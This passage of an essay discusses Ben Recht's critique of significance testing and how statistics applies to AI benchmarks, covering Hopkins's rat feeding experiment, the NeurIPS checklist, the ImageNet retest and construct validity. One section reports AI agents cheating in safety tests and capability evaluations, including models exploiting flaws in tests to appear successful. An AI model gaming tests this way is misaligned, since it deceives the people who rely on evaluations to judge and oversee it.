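Meehl's colleagues often replied that significance tests had worked well in agriculture, where the statistician R. A. Fisher developed much of the method. Meehl answered that in agriculture the statistical hypothesis is almost the same as the claim of interest, such as that manure grows more corn than potash. A theory of dreams implies far more than a difference between two groups, so finding that difference leaves most of the theory untested.

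Recht's example of a discovery made without a significance test also comes from nutrition research. He used it in the Meehl series and returned to it in "Steampunk Data Science", a seven-part essay on vitamins posted in February and March 2026. In *Defining Normal to See Abnormal*, Recht (2026) describes how F. Gowland Hopkins, a Cambridge biochemist, showed that milk contains something young rats need in order to grow.

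The experiment that Recht describes comes from Hopkins's 1912 paper, *Feeding Experiments Illustrating the Importance of Accessory Factors in Normal Dietaries*. Hopkins used 16 male rats in two groups of eight with the same average weight. He fed them a purified mixture of casein (a milk protein), starch, sugar, lard and salts, although Recht writes that they ate bread. One group also got 3 cubic centimeters of milk per rat each day. On day 18 Hopkins moved the milk to the other group, which makes this a crossover experiment. Hopkins got his first results in 1906 and 1907, and accounts sometimes date the experiment to 1906, but he ran the experiments in the paper later, to make those results more quantitative. He reported them to the Biochemical Club in October 1911.

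| Average weight | Day 0 | Day 18 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk for the first 18 days only | 44.4 g | 74.6 g | 72.2 g |
| Milk from day 18 only | 44.6 g | 48.1 g | 76.2 g |

The effect is even more striking in the individual rats than in the averages. In the first 18 days, those with milk grew by 64% to 74% and those without it by 4% to 11%. After the switch, every rat that now got milk gained at least 25 grams. Of the eight that no longer got it, seven lost weight and one gained 0.1 grams.

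Recht remarks that scientists didn't need a hypothesis test to see this. A test would have supported the same conclusion, since if milk made no difference, the chance that eight rats picked at random would turn out to be the eight fastest growers is 1 in 12,870. But the groups didn't overlap, so the calculation adds little. Hopkins also knew how much healthy rats vary, because he had fed 50 of them on bread and milk and recorded how long each took to double its weight. In 19 of the 25 males it took 13 to 15 days. The crossover ruled out the possibility that the first group was merely hardier, because a hardier group would have gone on growing after day 18.

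The size of the effect showed that milk mattered, but not why. The rats might have eaten more when they had milk. Hopkins did not measure food intake in this experiment, but he did in the others in the paper. In one of them, rats without milk began to lose weight on the ninth day while eating more than enough for rapid growth. The milk was also too small a part of the diet, about 4% of the solid food or less, to matter as ordinary nourishment. Hopkins needed these further experiments to conclude that the diet without milk lacked some necessary substance, so even with an overwhelming effect, he still had to check his auxiliary assumptions.

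Recht thinks such results still occur. In *For All The Cows* he sets Hopkins's plot beside a 2021 plot for people taking semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic. Both plots track average weight over time and show the effect of starting and stopping a treatment. Recht grants that treatments like this are rare.

Recht still sees value in small and fragile findings. He writes that they are "likely illusory", but compares them to scattered puzzle pieces from which scientists can sometimes make out the picture. He advises researchers not to worry about the distribution of p-values and to think hard about making their data and code reproducible. *Learning From the Mess* (Recht, 2026) gives examples from the history of vitamin research. Elmer McCollum of Wisconsin wrongly concluded that rats did poorly on purified diets because the food was unappetizing. A team at Yale refuted this and, in the process,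 strengthened the case for essential amino acids. Their work in turn led McCollum and Marguerite Davis to vitamin A. Wilhelm Stepp, a German physician, was on the right track with mouse experiments that nobody could reproduce. Recht doubts that stricter methods would have led to these discoveries sooner.

These posts don't mention Meehl, but his argument suggests a limit to their optimism. McCollum's mistake was useful because others could expose it by feeding rats, and the effects were large enough to give a clear answer. In the fields Meehl worried about, the next study is likely to be another test of whether an effect goes in the predicted direction, which a worthless theory has a good chance of passing. Researchers in those fields can accumulate findings for decades without learning which ones belong in a correct theory.

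## Recht on statistics in AI evaluation, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, about three months after he finished the Meehl series, Recht asked why drug regulators, technology companies and journals still insist on significance tests if the tests give theories such weak support. The philosopher Deborah Mayo had given a seminar in Berkeley's statistics department, and Recht was on the panel that discussed it.

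### Tests as probes and tests as rules

Mayo defends significance tests as a way of finding errors. In her account, a claim passes a *severe test* only if it would probably have failed that test if it were false. This is close to Meehl's idea of a risky prediction, and Meehl cited her alongside Popper and Salmon. Recht wrote after the seminar that a century of "fighting and browbeating" had not made statistical tests severe in practice, and that statisticians should therefore stop teaching that they are.

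Mayo (2024), in *Response to Ben Recht’s post (“What is Statistics’ Purpose?”)*, replied that Recht was blaming the tests for their misuse. A significant result severely tests only the denial of the null hypothesis. It does not support the theory that led the researcher to expect an effect, and statisticians have long known that inferring the theory from the result is a fallacy. This defends the tests but does not answer Meehl's complaint. A psychologist who followed Mayo's advice would learn only that two groups differ, which the crud factor makes likely anyway.

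Recht answered that tests are rules that communities set for their own purposes. In an A/B test, for example, a technology company shows two versions of a feature to randomly chosen users and keeps the new one if it does significantly better. Recht had met nobody who thought this severely tested a claim about the software, but he considered it useful quality control. Mayo replied that a test can control quality only because it has suitable error rates. She seems right. A rule to decide by coin toss, agreed in advance, would be just as transparent, but it would let through half of all useless features.

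In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, which followed in January 2025, Recht separates "ex ante policy", meaning rules that people agree on before they collect data, from "ex post inference", meaning conclusions about theories or the world that they draw afterwards. Significance tests and confidence intervals belong to the first kind. Suppose a trial assigns *n* people at random to a drug or a placebo. Regulators could agree to approve the drug if the correlation *R* between treatment and recovery is large enough:

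*R* ≥ *t*/√*n*

The threshold *t* is usually about 2. Random assignment alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*, so the drug passes if its correlation is at least about twice that. The minimum is 0.1 with 400 people and 0.02 with 10,000.

The US Food and Drug Administration and drug companies have interpreted the legal requirement for "substantial evidence" as two randomized trials with results significant at the 0.05 level. A useless drug would show a significant benefit in one such trial 2.5% of the time, and in two in a row about once in 1,600 attempts. If its maker could run five trials and submit only the best two, the chance would rise to about one in 170. The one-in-1,600 rate therefore depends on everyone following rules they fixed beforehand.

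Recht's division keeps significance tests for roughly the kinds of questions where Meehl thought they worked, such as which fertilizer grows more corn, though Recht does not cite Meehl on this point. But he also counts journals' demand for significant results as regulation. Meehl's paradox suggests that this is bad regulation, because in a large study a worthless theory can pass a significance test about half the time. Recht's framework allows for this, since a community can change rules that serve it badly, but it does not identify which rules those are.

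### The NeurIPS checklist

In July 2025 Recht came across a rule of this kind in his own field. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were complaining that papers lacked proper error bars, the marks on a chart that show how much a result might vary. He found that authors had to fill out a checklist that included a question about error bars.

The 2021 checklist had one line on statistics, a question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example after rerunning an experiment with different random starting points. Recht thought this was fair, because some training methods give very different results from run to run. In 2023 the organizers added statistical significance to the question. By 2024 the item had become a long paragraph on how to calculate error bars, which assumptions to state and when to avoid claiming a 96% confidence interval. The whole checklist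 had grown to 3,800 words, about twice its original length.

Recht took this as confirmation that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules" for getting approval. He understood why drug approval needs such rules, but nobody had explained how these would improve conference papers. He was especially puzzled by error bars on small tests, such as a mathematics exam with 15 questions. He argued that it is interesting if a machine can solve even one of the problems, and that readers can look at the answers themselves.

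He extended the complaint to what he called "classical inferential statistics", his label for significance tests, error bars and related frequentist claims about unseen data. He thought machine learning researchers had repeatedly gotten bad advice from it, and that the field had advanced because they shared data and code and competed on the same problems. The only requirement he favored was more openness in code, data and models. NeurIPS did not require authors to release code, and Recht attributed this to the influence of companies that want to keep their code secret.

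Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a post on Gelman's blog, asked what lay behind this hostility. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots, and their answers vary from run to run. In the comments, Hullman said that authors often compare methods in a few settings and then write as if theirs should replace all earlier ones. She didn't think significance tests were the answer and worried about false rigor, but she asked what would restrain the hype if better reporting of uncertainty would not.

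A commenter replied that overgeneralizing is a systematic error, which error bars don't measure. The top models on a public coding leaderboard had not matched the commenter's experience, because the commenter used a different programming language, tools and prompts. Recht strongly agreed, and his answer to Hullman was that if the code is open, readers can try it and decide for themselves.

Gelman called the checklist a nightmare of red tape and saw little value in the endpoints of confidence intervals. But he thought that Recht had jumped from the reasonable claim that language models don't *need* new statistical foundations to the claim that statistics is arbitrary, and that a committee's bad recommendations don't discredit the whole discipline. In his reply, Recht quoted and agreed with Gelman's sympathetic remarks about researchers' freedom, but did not address this criticism.

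Arbitrariness is also a weak objection to the NeurIPS rules on Recht's own theory. He defends the 0.05 threshold for drugs, though it is arbitrary, because regulators need to draw a line somewhere. His stronger objection is that the NeurIPS rules have no clear purpose. A drug trial ends in a decision to approve or reject, and everyone knows the threshold beforehand. The NeurIPS checklist governs how authors describe their error bars but doesn't specify what result would justify accepting a paper.

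### The ImageNet retest

Recht trusts competition partly because of an older experiment on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. If researchers keep adjusting their models to score higher on the same test, the models may end up suited to its quirks. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians prescribed locking test data in a vault, practitioners did the opposite, and benchmarks somehow worked anyway.

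Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage the reuse had done. ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They also made a new 2,000-image test for a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10.

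Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet, the network whose 2012 victory helped start the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them therefore grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test, the gap should have shrunk.

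The team suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. To check, they assembled three versions of the new test from the same pool, choosing images by the share of workers who had selected each one as an example of its class. This share averaged 71% for the original images.

| How the team chose images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
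| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the later networks. This supports Recht's view that systematic errors can be much larger than sampling errors. It also means researchers can trust ImageNet's rankings more than its scores. The team could not rule out that reusing the test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

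The experiment also used classical inferential statistics. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most about one point either way, so chance could not explain an 11-point drop. Without that calculation, the team would have had no good reason to look for another cause.

Recht and Mayo discussed benchmarks again at a conference at Emory University in March 2025. The philosopher Ben Jantzen suggested that climbing a leaderboard resembles trying analyses until one comes out significant. Mayo answered that competitions hide some of their test data to prevent this. She reports in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (Mayo, 2025) that Recht seemed to doubt that such safeguards were necessary. He had written that he didn't see the overfitting his own analysis predicted and had "no idea why".

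The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on Mayo's post, worried less about competitions than about papers that introduce a new method. Their authors choose the test, tune the new method carefully for it, and make little effort to tune its rivals. The new method often wins by a margin far beyond chance, and a significance test can't correct for how the authors set up the comparison. Hennig's point supports Recht's doubts about error bars, but it also limits what the ImageNet retest can justify, because that experiment tested models from many groups that had competed on the same benchmark for years, rather than a new method that its own authors had compared with rivals.

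### When one success is enough

Whether 15 questions are enough depends on what someone wants to learn from them. Suppose one model answers 9 correctly and another answers 11. Both can solve problems of this kind, and no error bar is needed to show it. To judge which is better, one can treat the scores as independent and calculate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of questions to another:

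√(0.60 × 0.40/15 + 0.73 × 0.27/15) ≈ 0.17

If the true difference were the observed 0.13, a test would need about 190 questions per model to detect it 80% of the time. Comparing the individual answers doesn't help much. The second model may have solved the same nine problems as the first and two more, but when two equally good models disagree on exactly two questions, there is a 50% chance that the same model gets both right.

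Recht has a better case against the usual formula for error bars. If a model answers all 15 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model that can solve 82% of such problems would get a perfect score about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against this formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends other frequentist and Bayesian methods for calculating uncertainty, whereas Recht would leave the uncertainty out.

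Recht's argument works best for mathematical proofs. If a proof-checking program accepts a proof of the intended theorem, one success is enough. Earlier failures may show that the proof took a lot of work to find, but they don't make it less correct.

One run can prove that an AI agent is capable of cheating, but a company deciding whether to use the agent also needs to know how often it will cheat, which takes more evidence to establish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 its figures included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

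If each figure came from 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of the difference between Astra and Sol would be about 0.4 points. That is larger than the difference itself, so their order could easily be due to chance. The difference between Astra and Neon would be about eight standard errors. But runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence about new situations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would measure that average more precisely, but they would not show how often new tasks resemble the scenario in which the agent cheated.

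Cheating can also make a single success misleading. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Error bars would not reveal this, so Recht's advice to look at the answers is sound here, provided people also look at how the model reached them.

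### Beating the experts on average

Recht dealt with averages more directly in his September 2025 analysis of Meehl's 1954 book. Its evidence includes Burgess's comparison of his parole score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men each method expected to succeed, the first psychiatrist was right about 85%, the second about 80%, and Burgess's score about 86%. Among those expected to violate parole, they were right about 30%, 51% and 51%, respectively. The score gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 comparisons. Statistical methods were more accurate in 52% of them, clinicians were more accurate in 10%, and the two were about equal in the rest.

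Recht considers this result almost inevitable, because under squared-error scoring the best forecast for people with the same data is their group's rate. Penalizing mistakes differently can lead to different decisions. He calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of how to measure success determines the best decision.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 prisoners with the same record would reoffend, and that a parole board must treat them all alike. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the board should release them all, since that makes 30 mistakes instead of 70. If a wrongful release counts three times as much as a wrongful detention, releasing the same prisoners counts as 90 mistakes and detaining them as 70, so the board should detain them all.

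The argument shows that the best possible rule is statistical, but a particular formula can still do worse than an expert. With only five past cases, the estimated rate in this group would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, and an experienced psychiatrist might well do better. With 100 cases, the typical error falls to about 5 points. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they have stopped predicting well. The studies are still needed to show that real formulas usually beat experts despite these problems.

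A claim that AI beats experts at diagnosis may describe the same kind of contest. Its relevance to a hospital depends on whether the doctors could examine the patients or saw only the records given to the machine, and on whether a missed cancer counted the same as a false alarm. If the contest matches the hospital's work, the AI's advantage is real, since a better average can mean more patients correctly treated. Recht's argument is much less useful for explaining success at open-ended work, such as finding a proof, where the machine is not choosing from a short list of outcomes. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers.

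### Open code, risky predictions and construct validity

Recht's remedy suits the abuses Hennig described well. With open code and data, a skeptical reader can tune the losing method properly and rerun the comparison. But openness can weaken a test, because developers may train their models on public questions. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. WeatherBench, a public benchmark for weather forecasts, partly avoids this problem by using the most recent year's weather as its default test.

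Meehl would have asked for riskier predictions. In AI, developers could predict a model's score on a test that doesn't exist yet, or say which related tasks it will improve at and by how much. The ImageNet retest came close to testing predictions like these, although Recht didn't make the connection. If accuracy carried over exactly to new images from the same source, each model's score should have stayed within about a point of the original. That prediction failed badly, but the prediction that better models would remain better held across nearly the whole ranking.

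Other researchers have turned to *construct validity*, which concerns whether a test measures what people claim it measures. Meehl and Lee Cronbach set out the idea for psychological tests in 1955. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to AI with a formula much like Meehl's chain of premises:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

*M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models, *A* is the set of additional assumptions, *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and ∧ means "and". For ImageNet, the conclusion might be that a model's error rate applies to image classification in general. That requires the classes and labels to represent the task fairly, but 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and about a fifth of the images could reasonably have more than one label. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the conclusion about error rates and accept a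 weaker one, that models which rank higher on ImageNet tend to be better at classifying images.

They also examine a failed attempt at prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams used survey data on 4,242 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. These low scores do not necessarily mean that lives are unpredictable. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support network outside the family. In a separate post, Recht likewise argued that such a failure might reflect poor data or badly chosen outcomes.

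Claims about the general abilities of language models require more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest checking whether scores on a test of legal reasoning, for example, correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability and are independent of scores on unrelated tests. If a model does well on one legal reasoning test and badly on another, at least one of them may be measuring something else. Publishing the code and adding error bars would make both scores easier to check, but would not show which test measures legal reasoning.
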